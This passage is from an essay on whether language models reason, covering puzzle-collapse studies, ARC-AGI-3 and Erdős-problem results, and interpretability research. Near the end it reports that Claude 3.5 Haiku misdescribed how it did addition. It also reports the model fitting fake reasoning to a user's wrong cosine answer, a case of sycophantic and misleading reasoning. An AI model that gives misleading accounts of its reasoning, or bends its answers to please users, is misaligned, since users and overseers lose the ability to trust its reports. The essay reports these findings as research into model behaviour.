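The Apple finding still shows that reasoning models of 2025 could state a correct procedure but couldn't reliably carry it out for a few hundred steps. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a model to do exact work unaided. But it is much weaker as evidence for pattern matching, because a system that understood the puzzle but made occasional mistakes would produce a similar graph.

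The comparison between puzzles may be better evidence of pattern matching. Claude could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but not an 11-move River Crossing, and the Apple researchers suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles. But Lawsen points out that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Anyone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi can work out each move directly, while River Crossing requires a search. To test this explanation, researchers would need puzzles that are equally hard but differ in how often they appear in the training data.

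### How people compare

Mirzadeh's team wrote that they wouldn't expect such variable scores from a school pupil who understood the mathematics, but neither Apple study tested people on its problems. A person who gets 99.9% of moves right and never notices a mistake would also solve the ten-disk puzzle only about 36% of the time. At two seconds per move, the attempt would take 34 minutes.

People usually have the disks in front of them, though, and can see at once that a large disk won't go on a small one. A model that writes out a list of moves has to keep track of the position from its own text. *LEAD* (2026) describes tests that separate choosing moves from tracking the position. The prompt contains the best strategy, and the model must write each move and the resulting position, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a correct one recorded wrongly. In one version, the model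 sees only the current position and makes a single move, much like a person looking at the pegs.

Human reasoning also depends on what a problem is about. People are tempted to accept the invalid argument "All fruits contain sugar. Bananas contain sugar. Therefore bananas are fruits" because its conclusion is true. If "cola" replaces "bananas", the logic is the same but the mistake is obvious. Psychologists call this a content effect, and *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022) found similar effects in language models.

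This makes a changed answer after rewording weak evidence that a system doesn't reason, unless we are willing to say the same about people. But it doesn't show that models reason as people do. Models learned from text by people who make these mistakes, and a system that only imitated that text would probably repeat them. Human-like errors are therefore about as likely if the autocomplete view is right as if the AGI view is. Errors that people rarely make would be more informative. Subtracting small kiwis may be one of them, but someone would have to give the question to a large enough group of adults to find out.

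### Longer chains and the use of tools

Studies published in 2026 still find the collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the method to nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and again reports that accuracy falls sharply once solutions are long enough. The models it tested include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025, so it confirms the older result but doesn't show whether newer models have the same problem.

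*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) bears more directly on whether a chain of thought works beyond the training data. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the examples a model learned from. The study used circuit problems, in which deeper circuits require more steps. Without tools, two frontier models' performance collapsed on deep circuits. When they could write and run code, both solved all ten of the shallower problems, and their chance of getting each further step right stayed much more stable as depth increased. Ten problems are very few, but the contrast is consistent with Lawsen's result for the Tower of Hanoi.

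With tools, a model no longer has to carry out hundreds of steps without a slip, but it still has to understand the problem in order to write a program that fits it. If the AGI view is right, tools should help in this way. The result is also consistent with the autocomplete view if the programs closely resemble code in the training data, which is likely for the Tower of Hanoi and less likely for problems that researchers designed to be unfamiliar. The results with tools are also more relevant to agents, because their scaffolds usually let them run code.

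Most of this evidence concerns longer versions of problems whose steps are familiar. A model could fail at these because it loses track of which step it is on, yet still find a new method when a problem requires one. A model could also follow a known procedure for a million steps without error but fail when no known procedure applies, which is the kind of weakness that tests such as ARC-AGI are designed to detect.

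## Unfamiliar problems: ARC-AGI-3 and open questions in mathematics

Both sides accept new problems as a test, at least in principle. Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough test, and Chen and colleagues count success on new olympiad problems as evidence of general intelligence. In 2026, models made fast progress on games without instructions and on unsolved mathematical questions, which are both harder tests of this kind.

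### How a problem can look new without being new

A puzzle that nobody has published may still resemble thousands of puzzles in a model's training data. This seems to have happened with the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first version, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses rules with several steps, so a task takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. Each task has its own rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, bases official scores on private tasks.

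A developer can get around these precautions by having a model write similar puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, training on the successful reasoning and repeating the process millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the foundation says it believes something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning when given grids of plain numbers. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to 3 and 6, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show that it had seen the rules behind the private tasks.

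Claims about mathematics are even harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat four complaints by the mathematician Terence Tao: companies announce successes but not failures, they often don't say what the attempts cost, mathematicians may have steered the model, and part of the solution may already be in the literature. The number of attempts matters because even an unreliable system will probably succeed once if it tries enough times. A proof found this way is still valid, but it is weaker evidence of the system's ability.

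### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so has to work out what the keys do, how the objects behave and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The designers avoided letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go". The games assume only basic knowledge, for example that objects still exist when covered and that some of them pursue goals. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

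The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus, up to a cap, for beating the human figure. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, out of a total of 15, so a model that finishes the first three levels at half the human's efficiency and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

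The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but ten members of the public tried each game, and it kept only those in which at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for each level comes only from players who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public demonstration games. A score of 100% therefore means playing like a fairly good human player who never gets stuck.

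When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised figures. That is far below the 6.7% it would have earned by finishing just the first of five levels as efficiently as the human player. In July, the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

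### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and shortens the record when it gets too long, as OpenAI products such as Codex do.

In July, OpenAI complained that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief comments on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI turned on the two memory settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

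Astra's scores on the private games show a similar effect at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard column, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning does all its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

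OpenAI quoted 99.9% when it launched Astra. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing companies, and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the conditions used for that score. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which was misleading because Sol had used the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that the site's own coverage had made the same mistake.

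The Next Web's headline goes too far, though. Sol had very similar memory settings in OpenAI's July experiment and still scored only 38.3%, on games that the foundation describes as easier than the private ones. Better memory can't account for the rest of the difference between the two models.

The foundation's original reason for distrusting harnesses doesn't apply very well here either. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, presumably because the harness contained strategies that suited only some games. The Provider Adapter only lets the model remember what it was thinking, as human players do, and contains no strategies. The 99.9% figure therefore seems more informative about whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game.

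### What the games show about Astra

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Blind trial and error is very unlikely to explain this. The designers had also rejected any level, apart from the easy opening ones, that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. The model could still have searched through a great many possibilities in its reasoning, which doesn't count as actions. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game plus a bonus for each one they completed.

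Astra wrote its notes in a compact notation that it invented for each game. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn number, the player's position, the fact that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. Other notes list rules and planned sequences of moves. Together, the notes amount to a world model written as text, and it was accurate enough to win. This behaviour doesn't fit the claim that models produce text without reference to any model of the world.

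One possible objection is that Astra may have trained on similar games. The private games deliberately use different rules from the 25 public ones, but a company could generate thousands of games in the same format and train a model on those, and outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI did. If it did, the result would be weaker evidence of how Astra handles something completely unfamiliar, although Astra would still have had to work out the rules of each private game. People who have played many video games have a similar advantage, and the testers also got some practice, since they tried about nine games in a session.

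ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which most real situations lack.

### Open problems on a fixed budget

FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, used to be one of the hardest tests for AI models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part. Those problems have known answers, so Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a test from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most of them posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most interesting and difficult.

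A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. This addresses most of Tao's complaints, because the researchers chose the problems in advance, reported the failures and gave the models no help.

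Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Astra raised its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and other settings. Those attempts and the original run together cost over $220,000, and 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems all failed.

The low score may partly reflect the demand for a Lean proof. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures in May 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written proof could cite.

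Luck doesn't explain all of the successes, since Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the four proofs of problem 126 use three distinct arguments, which give results of different strength. If the model had been reproducing a proof from a forgotten paper, it would more likely have given the same argument each time.

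### A short proof of an old conjecture

One of the five solutions is mostly simple enough to follow. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with $n$ vertices and more than $\frac{k-2}{2}n$ edges must contain every tree with $k$ vertices.

For a graph with six vertices and trees with four, the limit is six edges. Two separate triangles have exactly six edges and contain no tree with four vertices, because no four of their vertices are connected. According to the conjecture, any graph with six vertices and seven edges must contain both trees of this size, a path through four vertices and a star with three arms.

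Astra's proof counts the neighbours of the first vertex in each of the $n!$ orderings of a graph's $n$ vertices. A vertex with $d$ neighbours comes first in $(n-1)!$ orderings and adds $d$ to the total each time. Each edge gives a neighbour to two vertices, so the total for a graph with $m$ edges is $2m(n-1)!$.

The proof then counts the same neighbours in another way. Fix a tree $T$ and read each order from the left. Whenever a neighbour of the first vertex turns up, check whether the vertices so far already contain a copy of $T$ that has the first vertex as its root. Let $C(T)$ be the number of neighbours for which they do. For a star with its root at the centre, at most $k-2$ neighbours in each order can come too early, because the next one completes the star. Other trees are harder, but Astra found an argument by induction that the average number of early neighbours is still at most $k-2$.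 This gives

$$2m(n-1)! \le C(T) + (k-2)\,n!$$

If the graph contains no copy of $T$, then $C(T) = 0$, and dividing by $2(n-1)!$ gives $m \le \frac{k-2}{2}n$. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain $T$. For example, with six vertices, seven edges and a four-vertex tree, the left side is 14 × 120 = 1,680 and the last term is 2 × 720 = 1,440, so $C(T)$ is at least 240 and the graph must contain a copy of the tree.

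Counting one thing in two ways and averaging over all orders are both standard techniques. Mathematicians had already proved many special cases, and a weaker version that needs twice as many edges is easy to prove. The new step was to find a quantity for which a single induction works for every tree. Bloom and Adamczewski call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Astra found the proof in one of three attempts, at a cost of $363.

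The model probably did recombine familiar techniques, as a defender of the autocomplete view can say, but Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often do this and that human mathematicians get credit for it. They also warn that experts will need time to tell which of the ideas are really new. Some earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems proved less original than they first appeared, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The one the article describes seems to be an exception. Given a single prompt, GPT-5.4 Pro treated the prime factors of a number as steps in a random process, apparently a new method for problems of that kind.

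### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) remarked that it didn't say how many problems it had tried without success. This time it said it had tried about 4,000 problems. That suggests a success rate near 9%, but this is a rough estimate because a family isn't the same as a problem and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough.

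About 42% of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). These proofs are very unlikely to be wrong if the Lean statement matches the original question, but they don't show that a result is new or important. People have to check the remaining results by reading them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

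Epoch AI's list is the clearest sign so far of how much the release contributed. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, including the five that Astra had solved earlier, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says OpenAI's release had solved many of them. Bloom had picked the conjectures before the release, so OpenAI can't have chosen them to make its model look good.

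How the model found its results is much less certain. OpenAI says that most came from one fixed procedure, which used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing on average. The exceptions include two of the most striking claims, about the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families and didn't release its prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that people should treat claims about solving problems with a single prompt as unverified until others can replicate them with the model. His objection is reasonable even where the proof is certainly correct, because it concerns the method.

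Some mathematicians have changed their minds quickly. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medallist, said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. By August 2026 he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), written by a mathematician who has long been enthusiastic about AI, claims that the October release shocked even the most stubborn sceptics.

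### Research without an answer key

A mathematical conjecture comes with a precise question and, in Lean, a reliable check on the answer, but most research has neither. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two AI papers that human researchers had not yet published. One was about the characters that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

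They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that kept crashing. Most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first ideas were also similar to the human researchers'. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them when the results were poor, and never fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded one of the papers, objected that the agent had concluded from a few failed tests that no method of that type could work.

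Over about fifteen rounds, a second copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better study. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when the researchers gave it one of the questions with OpenAI's own scaffold.

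The study was small, and neither model was as strong as Astra. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents had the technical skill to do better work but lacked the judgment to see that a line of research had failed and they should start again. That fits the foundation's view that reasoning models do well where training supplied enough knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers. It doesn't fit a strong version of the AGI view, in which a system with expert mathematical ability should also have ordinary research judgment.

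### The sceptics' reply

Gary Marcus made the most relevant objections before any of these results. When an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, he called the result impressive but asked what each problem had cost, how OpenAI had trained the model and whether the ability would transfer to other sciences, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. He had also argued that recent models increasingly depend on symbolic tools, such as programs that run code, to overcome language models' limits.

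The argument about tools explains little of this evidence. The olympiad model used no tools. Astra had mathematical software and a proof checker for the Erdős problems, but a checker can only reject bad proofs, and the other four models solved nothing with the same tools. Marcus's question about cost now has a good answer for Epoch AI's runs and a partial one for OpenAI's. His question about transfer has held up best, because Kirgis and colleagues found that agents with excellent technical skills still did poor research.

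Yann LeCun's standard, that a system shows intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, is harder to apply. Nobody had trained Astra on a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, because none was known. If "prior training" includes learning the techniques, Astra fails the standard, as does every mathematician. The standard would be more useful with a limit on how similar the training may be to the test. For ARC-AGI-3, only OpenAI knows how similar the training was.

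*From Solvers to Research* describes a way to limit that similarity, proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. In his "AlphaZero Test", named after a program that learned chess by playing against itself, a system would get an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture and have to decide whether it is true, without outside data or theory. Mathematicians proved the conjecture in the 1970s, but only with a large body of theory that others had already built. A system that succeeded would have had to invent the ideas it needed, so its proof could not plausibly be called a recombination of things it had read. A failure would show much less, as with Hassabis's Einstein test.

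## What researchers find inside the models

Success on new problems rules out stored answers, but it doesn't show how a network worked out its answers. One program could multiply three-digit numbers by looking up the products in a table, and another could use long multiplication. Both would give the same answers, but anyone who read their code would see the different methods and know that the first program will fail on four-digit numbers.

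Researchers can also look inside a language model if they have a copy of it. The model consists of billions of numbers rather than a readable program, so they need special methods to work out what the numbers do.

### Reading activations and changing them

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the layer updates using the activations of earlier tokens. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token.

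A probe is a small program that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a network keeps track of whose turn it is in a game, they record its activations from thousands of games, label each with the right answer, train the probe on most of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information.

The network may not use the information a probe finds, though. Mud on a driver's boots may show where he has been walking, but it doesn't affect how he drives. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from simpler information in the activations.

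An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations to encode a different fact, let the network finish, and check whether the output changes to match. If changing "White to move" to "Black to move" makes the network suggest Black's moves, it was using that fact. Interventions give stronger evidence than probes for the same reason that experiments give stronger evidence than correlations. However, a clumsy change can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

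### A board that the network never saw

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied both methods to Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each square, and no information that there was a board, that some squares were neighbours or that discs had colours. This put it in much the same position as Bender and Koller's octopus.

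After training, the network's top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this, because another copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with a disc on C5, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. At the seventh of the eight layers, a probe that was itself a small neural network was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% with an untrained network, so its accuracy came at least partly from what the trained network had learned.

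For the interventions, the researchers changed the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Measured against that board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, which started from positions that legal play can never produce, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Statistics about which moves usually follow which would be little help with a board that can't occur. This is very good evidence that the network used a representation of the board to choose its moves.

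A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong on at least 20% of squares. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work well when trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's, so its colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, in a combination that no weighted sum can express. This strengthened the original finding, because a weighted sum is too simple to work out the board itself. It also showed that a network can represent something in terms that researchers don't first think to look for.

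Othello-GPT is a tiny model trained only on Othello moves. But in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. The models' internal features for the board were also very similar.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a very different result with planets. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error at all. They wanted to know whether it had also learned the law that produced the orbits:

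$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the force between the planet and its sun, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers gave the network the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits and trained it to predict the rest. If the network already represented the orbits in Newton's terms, a few examples should have been enough. Its predictions were poor, but a simple method given the true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same examples.

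The researchers next trained the network on forces from thousands of solar systems and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, so it didn't depend on distance.

Vafa and colleagues included two true forces from each test orbit in the training data. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the force would be hard to infer from the orbit alone. But the masses don't change during an orbit, so given those two forces, the network only had to learn how the force varies with distance.

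They also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a small version of the task, with ten of the 450 values filled in, and the results were mostly poor. This is weaker evidence because the prompt didn't say that the values were forces. The models also had to write out all 450 answers, which makes the kind of slips that ruined long Tower of Hanoi solutions more likely.

The orbit result is compatible with the Othello result because predicting well doesn't always require knowing the cause. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them, and his description predicts their positions very well without reference to force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this contrast to distinguish a model of what happens next from a model of why it happens. In Othello, a model has less room to predict well without knowing the cause, because which moves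 are legal depends directly on where the discs are.

Even in Othello, networks seem to learn only as much as prediction requires. Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board after a list of moves. It often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' error rate of 1.7% per square, which is about one wrong square per board.

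Vafa and colleagues also tested whether networks use the board position when they learn a new task. They gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a transformer that had already learned Othello on 100 examples. If it relied on the position, it should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same position. It scored 0.70 out of a possible 1 for this consistency, while a network with no Othello training scored 0.71. Othello training did help a great deal on larger tasks. For example, it raised a transformer's accuracy at predicting which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. The network had evidently learned something reusable about the board, but not in a form that let it generalise from so few examples.

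These results weaken Hinton and Sutskever's argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it, because the orbit network made almost perfect predictions without learning the law of gravity. The results don't rule out that another network could learn it. Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can only test for a world model that researchers specify in advance.

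### How Claude answered three questions

Researchers know exactly what a network should represent when it models Othello or orbits, but not when it models ordinary language. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied individual answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they work. They replaced parts of the network with an approximation made of "features", each of which becomes active for something people can recognise, such as Texas. For each answer, they then drew a graph of which features influenced which others. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes these graphs as tracing the intermediate steps between a specific prompt and its response.

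In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could have answered "Austin" simply because the two cities often appear together in text. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using word association and two-step inference at the same time.

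In another example, the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model still produced one token at a time, but the early words in the line depended partly on the word that would end it.

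The third example was the sum 36 + 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to calculate that the answer ended in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. This method of calculation works for sums the model hasn't memorised, but schools don't teach it. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one and adding the tens.

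Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these examples are among the successes. The graphs describe an approximation of the network, so the interventions on the original model are especially important.

### When the stated reason isn't the cause

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real cause of an answer. The model's account of its addition was unfaithful, but the model was not necessarily lying, because it may have had no access to the two paths. Its training text contained many explanations of how people add, and it gave one of those. Anyone who holds the role-play view would expect this, since a helpful character would say that it carried the one.

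People do something similar. In an experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers secretly handed them the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, which psychologists call confabulation.

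The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache make this comparison and cite the addition result in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They add that people do have real introspection, though mostly of slow, step-by-step thinking. Someone who works out 36 + 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1 can usually say so. The unfaithful explanation is therefore a good reason to distrust what models say about themselves, but it doesn't show that they don't reason, since the same test would imply that people don't reason either.

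A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use it, but it can still mislead. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a number that fitted. Because the written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation, the example suggests that what an agent writes can be poor evidence of its motives.

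### A workspace of unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a more general way to read what a model is working with. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for activations that dispose a model to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated

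$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activations at layer $\ell$ for the token at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activations at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ would change $h_{\text{final},t'}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the model is, on average, most disposed to output. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens.

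Researchers had a model complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the activations for "spider" with those for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated intermediate step, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

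Gurnee and colleagues checked whether the swap had simply inserted the answer, since the activations for "ant" could already contain a trace of "6". They also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used that word before it had the answer.

They also tested whether different parts of the network use the same representation. They replaced "France" with "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed accordingly. But in a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. Country names worked best and numbers worst. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may not be good at finding them.

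The paper compares these representations with a "global workspace", a term from a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's processing unconsciously, and a small selection of information enters a shared workspace, where other systems can use it and the person can report it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the model has something with a similar function, but take no position on whether it has experiences.

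Their best evidence is that much of the model's work doesn't depend on this workspace. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. It evidently also had the information in another form, which it used to write but not to answer questions about the language.

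In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest words from the workspace at each position, apart from words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. Yet the model could still classify the sentiment of a text and predict most ordinary text much as before, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, hardly changed. Doing well on such exams and writing fluently are therefore weak evidence that a model is reasoning in several steps, even if it is able to.

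In the same test, the removal hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think that the written steps take over part of the workspace's function. If so, the text helps cause the answer, though it may still leave out other causes, such as a hint from the user.

### How far the comparison with a workspace goes

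Gurnee and colleagues describe several weaknesses of their lens. It finds only concepts whose name is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they are related, so "dog", "man" and "bites" would look the same whether the dog or the man did the biting. The researchers can't make sense of some lists or predict which new tasks will need the workspace.

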